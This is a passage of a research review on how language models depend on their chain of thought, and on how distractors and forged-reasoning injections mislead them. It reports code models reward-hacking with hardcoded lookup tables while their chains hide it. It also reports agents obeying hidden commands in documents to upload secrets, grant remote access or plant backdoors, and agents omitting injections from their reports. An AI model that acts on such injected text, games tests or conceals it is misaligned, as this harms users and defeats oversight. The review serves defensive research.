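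X holds the layer's inputs, W its weights and b a constant term. The mask m is 1 at the chain's tokens and 0 elsewhere. sg(W) equals W but is treated as fixed when computing the weight update. The two products add up to XW, so the layer's output stays the same, but only the chain's tokens can change W.

After training, all four models can see the whole prompt while they answer. The direct path may be weaker, but it is still open.

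The first experiment used arithmetic problems with a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer. The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary training, a model with 1 billion parameters followed wrong hints more and more often, while its chains of thought rarely mentioned them. All four methods made the chains mention the hint much more often. CoT Gradient also reduced the model's reliance on the hint. It produced the gain in accuracy on problems with wrong hints described earlier, and clearly beat the other three methods on those problems.

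A mention of the hint in the chain could be mere decoration. To check, Jia and colleagues changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the chain, by flipping its sign, doubling it or picking a random value. They measured how far each change moved the answer's probabilities (using the Kullback–Leibler divergence again) and combined the two results:

(KL_chain − KL_prompt) / (KL_chain + KL_prompt)

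The score is 1 if the answer depends only on the number in the chain of thought and −1 if it depends only on the number in the prompt. The score became increasingly negative during ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks. FACT also improved on ordinary training, but less consistently.

This experiment comes closer than any other on these training methods to planting text in the chain. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the chain has become more influential. For example, if the chain's effect stayed at 0.2 while the prompt's effect fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the score would rise from −0.5 to 0.33, but an attacker who changed the number in the chain would affect the answer no more than before training.

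The second experiment tested a shortcut that the models found for themselves. Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty code and were rewarded only for passing tests shown in the prompt. They soon learned to write a lookup table of the expected outputs for those tests instead of repairing the code. Whatever the training method, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain almost never showed the lookup table and instead read like normal debugging. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the table appear in the chain far more often, but the gradient mask did not, even though it had made the arithmetic hints more visible.

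### More wrong hints mentioned, but no fewer followed

The third experiment bears most directly on whether greater dependence on the reasoning makes a model easier or harder to mislead. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math, a large set of harder maths problems, using either ordinary reinforcement learning or CoT Gradient, and then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. They left out the two masks because the computing resources those methods need grow with the square of the text's length, and these responses could run to 10,000 tokens.

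The two models followed wrong hints at similar rates throughout training and were equally accurate without hints. But among responses that followed a hint, the ordinary model's chains became less likely to mention it as training went on, while with CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgement held steady and implicit mentions levelled off at around 90%. The gradient measures also showed the answer depending less on the prompt and more on the chain, including when the model followed the hint.

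In terms of the rough formula, some failures seem to have moved from the direct path into the chain while the total stayed about the same. This would make a monitor more useful, but a user without one would be no better or worse off.

The 90% figure probably overstates how much a monitor would learn. In the arithmetic experiment, an implicit mention meant only that the hinted number appeared somewhere in the chain. If the same rule applied here, a chain that reached the hinted number through faulty working would count, even if nothing in it showed where the number came from. The steady rate of explicit acknowledgement is better evidence that the hint's influence stayed visible.

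CoT Gradient reduced reliance on wrong hints in arithmetic but not here, most likely because the ordinary model learned to copy hints during arithmetic training, where copying usually earned the reward, and CoT Gradient interfered with that learning. The DAPO-Math training had no hints to copy, so any tendency to follow a suggested answer was probably there from the start, and nothing in the training discouraged it. The difficulty of the problems may matter too, because a model that can't work out the answer is less able to recognize a wrong hint. The experiments also used different models, so they can't separate these explanations.

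Jia and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They say their methods mainly improve faithfulness and auditability, and don't claim that the methods make a model robust to every shortcut.

### Rewarding steps that a program can check

Another way to tie the answer to the reasoning is to reward the individual steps. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, applied this to chess in a method called verifiable process supervision. They first trained models on 10,000 example analyses in a fixed format that lists candidate moves, each with a likely continuation and a chance of winning. During reinforcement learning, a program extracted these claims and checked them against a strong chess engine. The reward also depended on whether the model chose the candidate move it had rated most likely to win, which is the part that most directly links the answer to the reasoning.

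When rewarded only for the final move, one model with 8 billion parameters chose its own top-rated candidate in 31% of positions. With process supervision it did so in 98.5%, and its accuracy at finding the best move was about the same (54.5% versus 54.1%). In a small experiment on GSM8K, final accuracy was 76% with either reward, but process supervision raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 66% to 91%.

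Kim and colleagues then tampered with the chess analyses. When they reordered the estimated winning chances, the model with process supervision changed its move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on final moves alone. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the rates were 83.6% and 57.8%. The first comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model trained on final moves often gave its candidates nearly identical chances or omitted the estimates, so reordering changed less in its analyses. Even so, the supervised model followed false estimates nearly every time. Its own estimates were more accurate than the other model's, but that accuracy only reduces the errors it makes itself and doesn't protect it from errors introduced by someone else.

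Kim and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. One removed a reminder of how the pieces move, and the other allowed free-form reasoning. They write that accuracy fell less with process supervision, but their figures show it fell slightly more, by 2.0 and 4.8 points compared with 1.4 and 4.1 without it. The supervised model was still more accurate under every prompt. Neither change added anything irrelevant or misleading, so the experiment tested how well the models tolerate different instructions.

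### Rewards that discourage self-correction

The tests of dependence from the previous section can also serve as rewards. A developer can delete part of a chain, or plant an error in it, and reward the chain if this makes the original answer less likely. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *CRoS* that such rewards can produce less informative chains, with less exploration and self-correction. A plausible reason is that checking a result repeats information in the chain. The model can then still reach the original answer despite the deletion or planted error, so the chain receives a lower reward.

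In the rough formula, such training would raise dependence and lower recovery, and both changes make misleading text in the chain more dangerous.

Yu and colleagues propose changing the order of the steps and leaving their content alone:

F = ℓ(chain) − average of ℓ(shuffled chains)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the answer given the question and a chain. F is high when shuffling the chain's lines makes the answer less likely, which suggests that the order of the steps matters. Only responses with correct answers can receive this extra reward.

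Gemma-3-4B was trained on two kinds of puzzle and tested on five others. Accuracy was 46.8% with the shuffling reward and 41.8% with a reward for correct answers alone. Two rewards based on deleting parts of the chain each gave 34.2%, below the untrained model's 37.0%. A reward based on planted errors gave 43.0%, so the harm to self-correction doesn't always show up as lower accuracy.

One weakness of the shuffling reward is that the frozen model does the scoring, so the reward favours chains that the original model would depend on, and the model in training might use them differently. Another is that shuffling can move a final line that states the answer. Garcia found that small models often copy that line, so some of the measured effect may come from the line's position.

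When a hint changed the answer, models trained with the shuffling reward acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative. Because this measure leaves out cases in which the hint didn't change the answer, it doesn't show whether the models followed hints less often.

### The missing test

The experiments with FRODO, Markovian training, the four update-time methods and verifiable process supervision included swapped chains, garbled text, altered hints and false chess evaluations. None of them added an irrelevant sentence or a hostile instruction to an otherwise sound chain and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They therefore don't directly test the central claim that strengthening the link between chain and answer makes a model easier to mislead.

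The results on altered chains are a reason for concern, especially if a planted step is a fair stand-in for outside text, as Jia and Mu argue. But a model's sensitivity to planted errors is a poor guide to its sensitivity to distractors, because a planted error usually replaces a correct step, while a distractor leaves all the correct steps in place. A model that depends heavily on its chain might still reach the right answer by using the correct steps and ignoring the distractor.

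The two DAPO-Math models would be a good starting point for a direct test. They are equally accurate without hints and about equally likely to follow a wrong hint in the prompt, but the model trained with CoT Gradient depends more on its chain. Researchers could insert the same sentences, some irrelevant and some false, into both models' chains and let each model continue. They would need to record explicit corrections separately from cases where the model ignored the inserted text without comment. If the CoT Gradient model then gave more wrong answers, its greater dependence on the chain would be the most likely cause.

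## How irrelevant material in the prompt enters the reasoning

Many researchers have added irrelevant sentences to the prompt rather than to the chain of thought. Their results show how often these distractors cause wrong answers and, in a few cases, whether the distractor affected the answer through the chain of thought.

Suppose the pen problem has an extra sentence: "Eight of the pens left in the shop have blue caps." The question is still how many pens are left, and the answer is still 52. One chain might go: 12 times 6 is 72, 72 minus 20 is 52, eight have blue caps, and 52 minus 8 is 44. This is uptake, in which the model copies a true sentence correctly but turns it into a step of the calculation, perhaps because school problems rarely give a number that the solution doesn't need. Another chain might reach 52 and end with the observation that the colour of a cap doesn't change the number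 of pens.

The model might also subtract the 8, then correct the mistake and return to 52, which is uptake followed by recovery. It might reach 52 without mentioning the caps. Or it might reach 52 in the chain and then answer 44, in which case the distractor affected the answer by the direct path. Someone who grades only final answers can't tell which route the model took, because two of these five cases end in 44 and the other three in 52.

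### One added sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built an early test of this kind called GSM-IC. They chose 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, then made 58,052 new problems by adding one irrelevant sentence to each and varying that sentence. They used a sample of 4,000 for most of their tests. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every version they tried for only 6 of the 100 problems.

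These scores come from models that are now several generations old, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the totals. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when it wasn't. Sentences that reused a character's name also lowered accuracy more, while the size of the irrelevant number made less difference. When the model wrote 20 chains of reasoning for each problem, at least one reached the right answer 99.7% of the time, so a sentence that leads one chain to a wrong answer usually doesn't do so in all of them.

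One example shows two ways a chain of thought can go wrong. Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, and each bar lasts two months, so she will spend $48 in a year. An irrelevant sentence added to the problem says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one prompting method, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months and got $960. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, it repeated the sentence about the neighbour but didn't use the 10, and multiplied 8 by 12 to get $96.

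Shi and colleagues conclude from the second case that an irrelevant sentence can cause an error just by being in the chain. They may be right, but the sentence was also in the prompt and could have disturbed the arithmetic from there. To find out which, they would have needed to delete the copied sentence from the chain and let the model continue.

### More distractors and longer problems

GSM-IC grades only answers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, designed a benchmark called GSM-DC that also grades the chain. Their software generates each problem as a network of quantities, some of which the solution needs and some of which it doesn't. It can therefore vary the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps separately, and give each response three scores:

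- Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the chain has already defined.
- Path accuracy requires every necessary quantity and no extraneous ones, even if the arithmetic is wrong.
- Answer accuracy looks only at the final answer.

A chain that multiplies 12 by 6, gets 82 instead of 72, and then subtracts 20 fails on steps, although its path is right. If a chain works out how many pens don't have blue caps before correctly answering 52, it fails on path.

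Yang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, using 100 problems for each combination of number of distractors and number of steps. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Distractors reduced accuracy more on problems with more steps. Yang and colleagues describe this with a power law, in which the error rate grows as the number of distractors raised to some exponent. They give Grok's exponent as about 0.11 for two steps and 0.49 for five. The five-step exponent doesn't fit their own results, because an error rate that rises from 57% to 81% as distractors go from 1 to 15 implies an exponent of about 0.13. The direction of the trend is therefore more trustworthy than the formula.

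Answer accuracy also fell, but it stayed relatively high. Some of the gap between the answer scores and the step and path scores probably comes from the benchmark's design, rather than from models recovering from errors or reaching answers that didn't depend on their steps. All arithmetic in GSM-DC is modulo 5, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 5 counts, so a blind guess is right about one time in five. The step and path scores are also very strict. A chain that calculates an unnecessary quantity and then ignores it fails the path test, although nothing has misled the model. Matching the scores for each response in the same data could show how often a bad path led to a wrong answer, which separate averages for steps and answers don't show.

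GSM-DC also offers some evidence that a distractor can cause errors even when the model doesn't use it as a reasoning step. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on problems without distractors and tested it on problems with them. It found the right path in 41.3% of cases but got all the steps right in only 35.9%, so about one in eight of its correct paths contained bad arithmetic. For a copy trained with distractors, about one in fifty did. A monitor looking for irrelevant facts in the reasoning chain would miss these errors.

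### Text that resembles the task

Adding one or two irrelevant sentences to a school problem tests a model less severely than the material an assistant collects from searches, tools and old conversations. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added longer distractors to 11 existing sets of tasks, including competition maths, questions about retrieved documents, and customer-service work with tools. The distractor was a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives the average scores for three large reasoning models.

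| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary average of Gemini's 11 scores falls from 80.2 to 57.0 with hard negatives, a relative drop of 29% instead of the published 38%. The choice of mean matters even more for the headline result, a drop of about 80% for a distilled model with 8 billion parameters. Its ordinary average fell by 45%, but its harmonic mean fell much further because its score on one customer-service task went from 10.2 to 0.8.

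The damage also depended heavily on the task. With hard negatives, Gemini's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of questions about retrieved documents. That seems reasonable, since a maths problem contains everything the model needs, while a model that has to find its evidence in documents can't easily dismiss one that appears to be on the right subject.

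Lee and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to make models misaligned, and cite Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on questions that test for social bias. But Gemini scored 60.5 with hard negatives. It scored 90.0 with a random document and 84.0 with a random chat.

Lee and colleagues sorted distractors by how similar they were to the question, and found that models wrote more and scored lower as similarity increased. Longer distractors did not lead to longer responses, so the extra writing wasn't just an effect of longer prompts. Lee and colleagues think the models were checking whether the distractor was useful. But a model that considers a distractor and rejects it also writes more, so length alone doesn't measure how much the distractor influenced the reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) examines the separate question of whether long reasoning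 itself worsens performance.

The benchmark grades answers and actions, but Lee and colleagues also tracked the share of distracted reasoning chains while training models with a reward for finding the useful passage. That share fell as accuracy rose. They also found that a 4-billion-parameter model attended more to the distractor when it answered wrongly. This correlation could arise whether the distractor affected the answer directly or through the reasoning chain.

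Models can also take up irrelevant material repeatedly. When Lee and colleagues gave models tools and had them plan in several stages, scores improved on tasks without distractors but fell below those of the plain reasoning model on tasks with them. They suggest that the model uses an idea from a distractor at one stage as a premise at the next, which leads it to retrieve more irrelevant material.

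### Leftover instructions

Some distractors look like instructions. For example, a user might ask a model to translate a report that still contains an editor's note to shorten the second paragraph. The note was meant for someone else, and the model should translate it with the rest of the report. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark of such cases. Each example has one real instruction and a text containing three leftover ones, such as a request for a particular output format. The model passes only if it does the task, ignores all three leftover instructions and gets the format right. GPT-4o grades the responses, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgments for each model in a representative set.

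In the Qwen3 family of open models, with reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from about 66% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to about 38% for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues think larger models read too much into the text. In their view, a small model treats it all as material to process, while a large one distinguishes the real document from the part that looks like a request, and then fulfils the request. Leading commercial models generally did better, though none was fully robust.

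To see why size might hurt, they compared models' perplexity on correct and distracted responses. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text likely. The distracted responses had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and only 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. This fits their explanation, but the distracted responses all came from the largest Qwen3 model and the correct ones from Gemini 3 Pro. A larger Qwen3 model may find the distracted text more likely partly because its own writing is closer to that of the largest one.

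DistractionIF grades only the output, but its results with reasoning switched off help show how a leftover instruction affects that output. The model writes no chain of thought before it starts the task, so the instruction must act on the output directly. The decline in scores with model size therefore can't result from larger models relying more on their chains of thought.

Switching reasoning on lowered the scores of the ordinary Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, but raised those of three "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. In terms of the rough formula, a reasoning chain gives the leftover instruction another way to reach the output, but it also gives the model a chance to reject that instruction. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model. Size can't be the whole explanation, because one of the models that benefited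 has 30 billion parameters, fewer than the largest ordinary model. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of scale from that of the architecture.

Some of the leftover text resembles prompt injection, although nobody planted it to do harm. The list that Su and colleagues drew from includes requests to ignore all previous content and false claims to have the highest priority, both of which attackers also use.

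### Results on newer models

Irrelevant rules have little effect on how accurately the best models of 2026 solve logic puzzles. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses generated puzzles in which a model must classify a conclusion as true, false or unknown, given a set of rules. A distractor is an extra rule that shares terms with the real ones but doesn't change any conclusion. The table gives accuracy on 576 puzzles without distractors and 576 with 20 distractors each.

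| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 54.7% | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4% | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7% | 66.2% | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 87.9% | 9.4 |
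| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.4% | 26.4 |

Gemini made 2 mistakes without distractors and 7 with them. It would be wrong to treat GPT-4.1's 2% on GSM-DC as typical of models like Gemini, although the two tests differ in task and grading.

Reasoning models differ in how well they ignore irrelevant material. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, a 2026 benchmark of open models, kept the necessary deduction at four steps and added up to 128 irrelevant rules. Most models were stable with 32. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and gpt-oss-20b still answered every puzzle correctly with 128, but a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters dropped to 65% accuracy with 64. Neither model size nor reasoning training reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

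High scores on puzzles may not carry over to messier material. In a puzzle, a model can work through the logic to determine whether the conclusion depends on a rule about which animals have stripes. It is much harder to prove that a retrieved document or a colleague's note is irrelevant.

### Whether the answer follows the distracted chain

Reasoning made the *QMFOL* scores of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 far more stable, which counts against the simplest version of the worry that depending on a chain makes models easier to distract. It isn't a clean test of dependence, though. Reasoning mode also gives a model more room to check its work, and DeepSeek-V3.2 writes numbered steps even with reasoning off, so the comparison is partly between long chains and short ones. Zheng and colleagues score only the final label for distractors, so their figures can't show whether the irrelevant rules entered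 the chains.

The most direct evidence on whether answers depend on irrelevant material in the reasoning comes from models that reason about images. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) edited extra objects into photographs, such as a birdcage next to a vehicle, and asked models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify the main object. They then measured what share of the visual details in each chain of reasoning belonged to the added objects. When the added objects suggested a different class, Qwen3-VL-8B was right more than 97% of the time if that share was below 20%, and almost never if it was above 50%.

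A model might fill its chain with birdcage details because it was already going to answer "bird". To test this, Bae and colleagues blocked the answer's attention to certain words in the chain. Accuracy rose when they blocked the words that described the distractors and fell when they blocked the words that described the real object. The answer therefore drew on the chain's descriptions of both.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) also reports that models trained to reason generally mention distractors more often than the base models they came from, and that the difference holds among wrong answers too. Longer reasoning chains have more room to mention everything, so the difference alone doesn't show that the training made the models more distractible.

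Distraction probably doesn't start in the chain, though. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied the internal representations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, as it solved word problems. They took problems that the model got wrong because of a distracting clause and paired each with a version it got right, in which a neutral clause contained the same numbers. Then they copied the model's internal representation of the question from the neutral version into the distracting one, one layer at a time, and let the model write its own chain.

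Copying at any layer up to the 22nd had the full corrective effect on the probability of the final answer. By the 36th layer it had almost no effect, because the model had already taken a wrong plan from the question. Between these two layers, the model normally works out which operations the problem needs. The fault appeared in the same layers when the model answered without writing any reasoning.

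Qu and Gomes also located the sentence in each chain where the distractor's number first appeared, and found 134 attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier text) that made the model less likely to start that sentence. Their effect was too weak to prevent the wrong answers, but doubling their output corrected 51% of them, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads from other layers.

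In this model, uptake and the direct path seem to share a cause. The same faulty plan that makes a direct answer wrong also determines which steps the model writes down, so forcing the answer to follow the chain wouldn't remove that cause.

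## How injected text is taken for the model's own reasoning

A distractor affects a model as part of the question, but an attacker can also write text that the model treats as reasoning it has already done. Such text doesn't have to be persuasive, because a model has little reason to recheck a conclusion it seems to have already reached.

### What role tags are for

The software around a model adds the role tags to its text stream. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that users of a commercial service normally can't add real tags. If someone types one into a message, the software breaks it up into ordinary characters. An attacker who controls a web page therefore can't change the tool tag around its text, so the tag ought to be a safer guide than the wording to how far a model should trust that text.

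Developers gave reasoning its own role partly to make training easier. Models used to write their reasoning and their answer in the same stream, but a good answer is short and clean, while useful reasoning may be long and include dead ends. With separate roles, developers can train the reasoning and the answer differently.

A model also relies on text in its reasoning role, because later text has to build on earlier conclusions. If the model had to work out 12 times 6 again each time it used the 72, writing down the 72 would save nothing. This reliance makes the role worth imitating in injected text.

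A model could resist an injection by recognising that the text came from a web page, whatever the text contains. It could also recognise a familiar kind of attack, but then an attack with new wording might succeed. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mostly on recognising familiar attacks. They cite earlier work in which human attackers who kept adapting had success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

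### Role probes

To find out whether models go by the tags, Ye and colleagues built role probes, which estimate from a model's activations which role the model assigns to each token. Real conversations would make poor training data, because text under a user tag usually also sounds like a user. The researchers separated the two like this:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy under a different tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant (the visible reply) or tool.
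3. They ran the copies through the model and recorded its activations at every token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the tag from the activations.

The copies of a passage are identical, so the classifier can learn only what the tags do to the activations. For each token t, with activations h_t, it gives a probability for every role. The probability for reasoning is called CoTness:

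CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

Userness is the same measure for the user role.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, CoTness averaged 85% in the model's reasoning, 3% in the user's messages and 5% in the visible replies. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under user tags, the reasoning scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness.

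Since the probe had learned only the effect of tags, these scores suggest that reasoning-like wording produces much the same internal pattern as a reasoning tag. When wording and tag conflict, the wording has the stronger effect. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and argue that text that imitates a role also gains that role's authority.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four models. Text written by users kept a Userness of 76% to 88% even under tool tags. This test covered user and assistant text but not reasoning. In their less formal account, they add that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, that fewer clearly separated reasoning, and that gpt-oss-20b separates all roles unusually clearly. The internal evidence about reasoning therefore comes mainly from one model.

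Tags were also a weak signal for the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, a correctly tagged system prompt that began 100 tokens into the text scored about 5% as system text, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%.

### Forged reasoning in chats and agents

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion affects what models do. They placed forged reasoning in the user's message. This is text in the target model's reasoning style that argues for complying with a harmful request. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

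Across six OpenAI models, harmful requests alone and standard attacks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. Requests with forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for the most resistant model to over 80% for three others. On three models from other developers, they succeeded 74% to 92% of the time.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries with absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and those with plausible ones 63%, so the forgeries are unlikely to have worked by persuading the models.

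Style mattered far more. When another model rewrote the forgeries in plainer language but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. It fell sharply in every model, though the rewriting may have changed more than style. Changing only the sentence structure lowered the rate to 26%, and changing only the pronouns lowered it to 58%. It is unclear which models these last two results describe. Ye and colleagues attribute them to gpt-oss-20b, but the starting rate of 61% matches the average of all six models, and gpt-oss-20b was above 80% in the main test.

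The probes could also predict which attempts would work. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. But half of the attempts used the plain rewrites, so much of this rise may just reflect the difference between the original forgeries and the rewrites.

Injections are more dangerous when the model is an agent, because it can act on them. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command alone worked in 0% to 2% of cases, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% for every model. In one transcript, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to upload secrets, then followed the forged reasoning and tried to upload them.

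They also studied ordinary injections, which imitate a user's command and contain no forged reasoning. They put one fixed command into 212 different framings, some of which claimed it came from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b. The success rate rose from 2% when the command had the lowest Userness to 70% when it had the highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role each framing claimed.

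This is stronger evidence than the CoTness result because the wording of the command never changed. It still doesn't prove that role confusion causes the failures, since a framing could raise Userness and the success rate independently. A better test would change the internal representation directly without changing the text.

### Injections in the model's own style

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, tested thought injection on two newer open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. An agent had to summarise a business document containing hidden text. The hidden text was meant to make the agent either give an outsider remote access to its machine or insert a backdoor into a code repository. It was written as an ordinary request or as a passage in the reasoning style of one of the two models, and each version appeared with and without typed reasoning tags.

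The researchers ran every combination 50 times, read each transcript and counted only attacks that the agent carried out in full. The table gives the success rates.

| Hidden text | Goal | MiniMax, tags | MiniMax, no tags | GLM, tags | GLM, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Either | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax's style | Remote access | 42% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax's style | Backdoor | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
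| GLM's style | Remote access | 20% | 6% | 16% | 2% |
| GLM's style | Backdoor | 14% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary request failed in all 400 runs. Text in MiniMax's own style, with tags, succeeded in up to half of the MiniMax runs. GLM was much harder to mislead in any style.

Illendula and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the voice of the text, not on the instruction. Their comparison doesn't fully support this. They took the own-style text from reasoning that the target model produced when openly asked to do the task, so the text also contained a plan that suited that model, a problem they acknowledge. The rewriting experiment by Ye and colleagues isolates style better because it kept the argument the same.

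Injected text in MiniMax's own style succeeded about five times as often with typed tags, which seems harder to reconcile with role confusion. But a typed tag may just be another cue that an attacker can imitate. The software around an open model may also let typed tags through intact, in which case the model would receive the real marker.

The agents' final reports often didn't mention the injection. When the injected text was in the target's own style and had tags, 68% to 71% of MiniMax's reports and 90% to 100% of GLM's omitted it. For ordinary requests, the share was 0% to 18%. These figures include failed attacks. GLM never mentioned the own-style text meant to gain remote access, but it carried out the attack in only 16% of those runs. In the other 84%, the attack failed, but the user still wasn't warned about the hostile document.

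Illendula and colleagues also report that tags make a model less likely to disclose the injection. That holds for text in MiniMax's style, where removing the tags made omissions less common in all four comparisons. For text in GLM's style, removing the tags left omissions about as common on GLM and made them more common on MiniMax.

### Whether dependence on the chain makes this worse

These experiments show that a model can rely on outside text as if it were its own reasoning. Neither study tests whether forged reasoning does more damage when a model's answer depends more on its chain of thought, because neither compares models that differ only in how strongly their training ties the answer to the chain.

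The inference also assumes that such training strengthens the influence of anything that resembles reasoning. Methods like CoT Gradient identify the chain by its position in the text. The model might learn to rely more on text in that position or on text in that style. If style and tags produce the same internal pattern, forgeries would probably gain influence too.

The same training methods might offer some protection, since they weaken the prompt's direct influence on the answer and a forgery usually sits in the prompt. But in an example from Ye and colleagues, the model's real chain adopts the forged conclusion. The forgery then affects the answer through the chain, so removing the prompt's direct influence wouldn't stop it. Researchers could measure both effects by giving the same forgeries to the two DAPO-Math models and comparing CoTness as well as success rates.

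Models don't act on everything that appears where their reasoning should be. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) planted harmful reasoning there for 100 harmful requests. The planted reasoning alone succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on three models, but it strengthened another attack, in which the researchers planted the opening of the visible answer. With a fixed opening, adding the planted reasoning raised the success rate from 19% to 65% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78% to 99% on Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 never went above 1%.

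Brůna and colleagues think the planted reasoning failed when used alone because it ended with a complete sentence, which left the model free to continue with a refusal. Style could be another reason, since an older, unrelated model had written the reasoning and it may not have resembled the target's own. That would fit with role confusion, but the experiment didn't vary the style. Only DeepSeek's interface had a reasoning field that the researchers could edit, so for the other two models they put an imitation of one at the start of the reply.

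Ye and colleagues write, without giving figures, that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to distrust their own. If this is right, resisting injected text can also weaken a model's tendency to follow its own reasoning. A model that can't tell its reasoning from a forgery has to be suspicious of both, so dependence on each falls in the rough formula, and its chain becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do.

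This argument is convincing only for claims that a model can check by reasoning. A model can check that 12 times 6 is 72 no matter who wrote it, and such checks improve recovery without making the chain less useful. But it can't use arithmetic or logic to check a claim such as "the user has already approved the payment", so it needs to know where that text came from.

### Defences based on where text came from

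The simplest such defence is to strip typed reasoning tags from untrusted text, but this works only against attacks that rely on those tags. For text in MiniMax's own style, removing the tags cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 8% for one goal and from 50% to 10% for the other, which still leaves a serious risk.

Illendula and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which short, generic thought injections tried to make models reveal customer records. Removing the tags lowered the leak rate from 13.4% to 3.8% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 13.5% to 9.8% on Qwen3.8-27B, but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They warn that removing tags can move leaks into the reasoning, where a filter that reads only the answer would miss them. Their percentages imply that this happened on Qwen3.8-27B, where leaks found only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 per 1,000 runs, but not on GLM-5.3-Flash,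 where they fell from about 19 to 11.

Illendula and colleagues propose a classifier that looks for reasoning-like text in documents and tool outputs. Ye and colleagues raise the possibility of flagging text whose probe score disagrees with its real tag. For example, text with high CoTness under a tool tag could be flagged before the model writes anything.

#### Training models to rank their instructions

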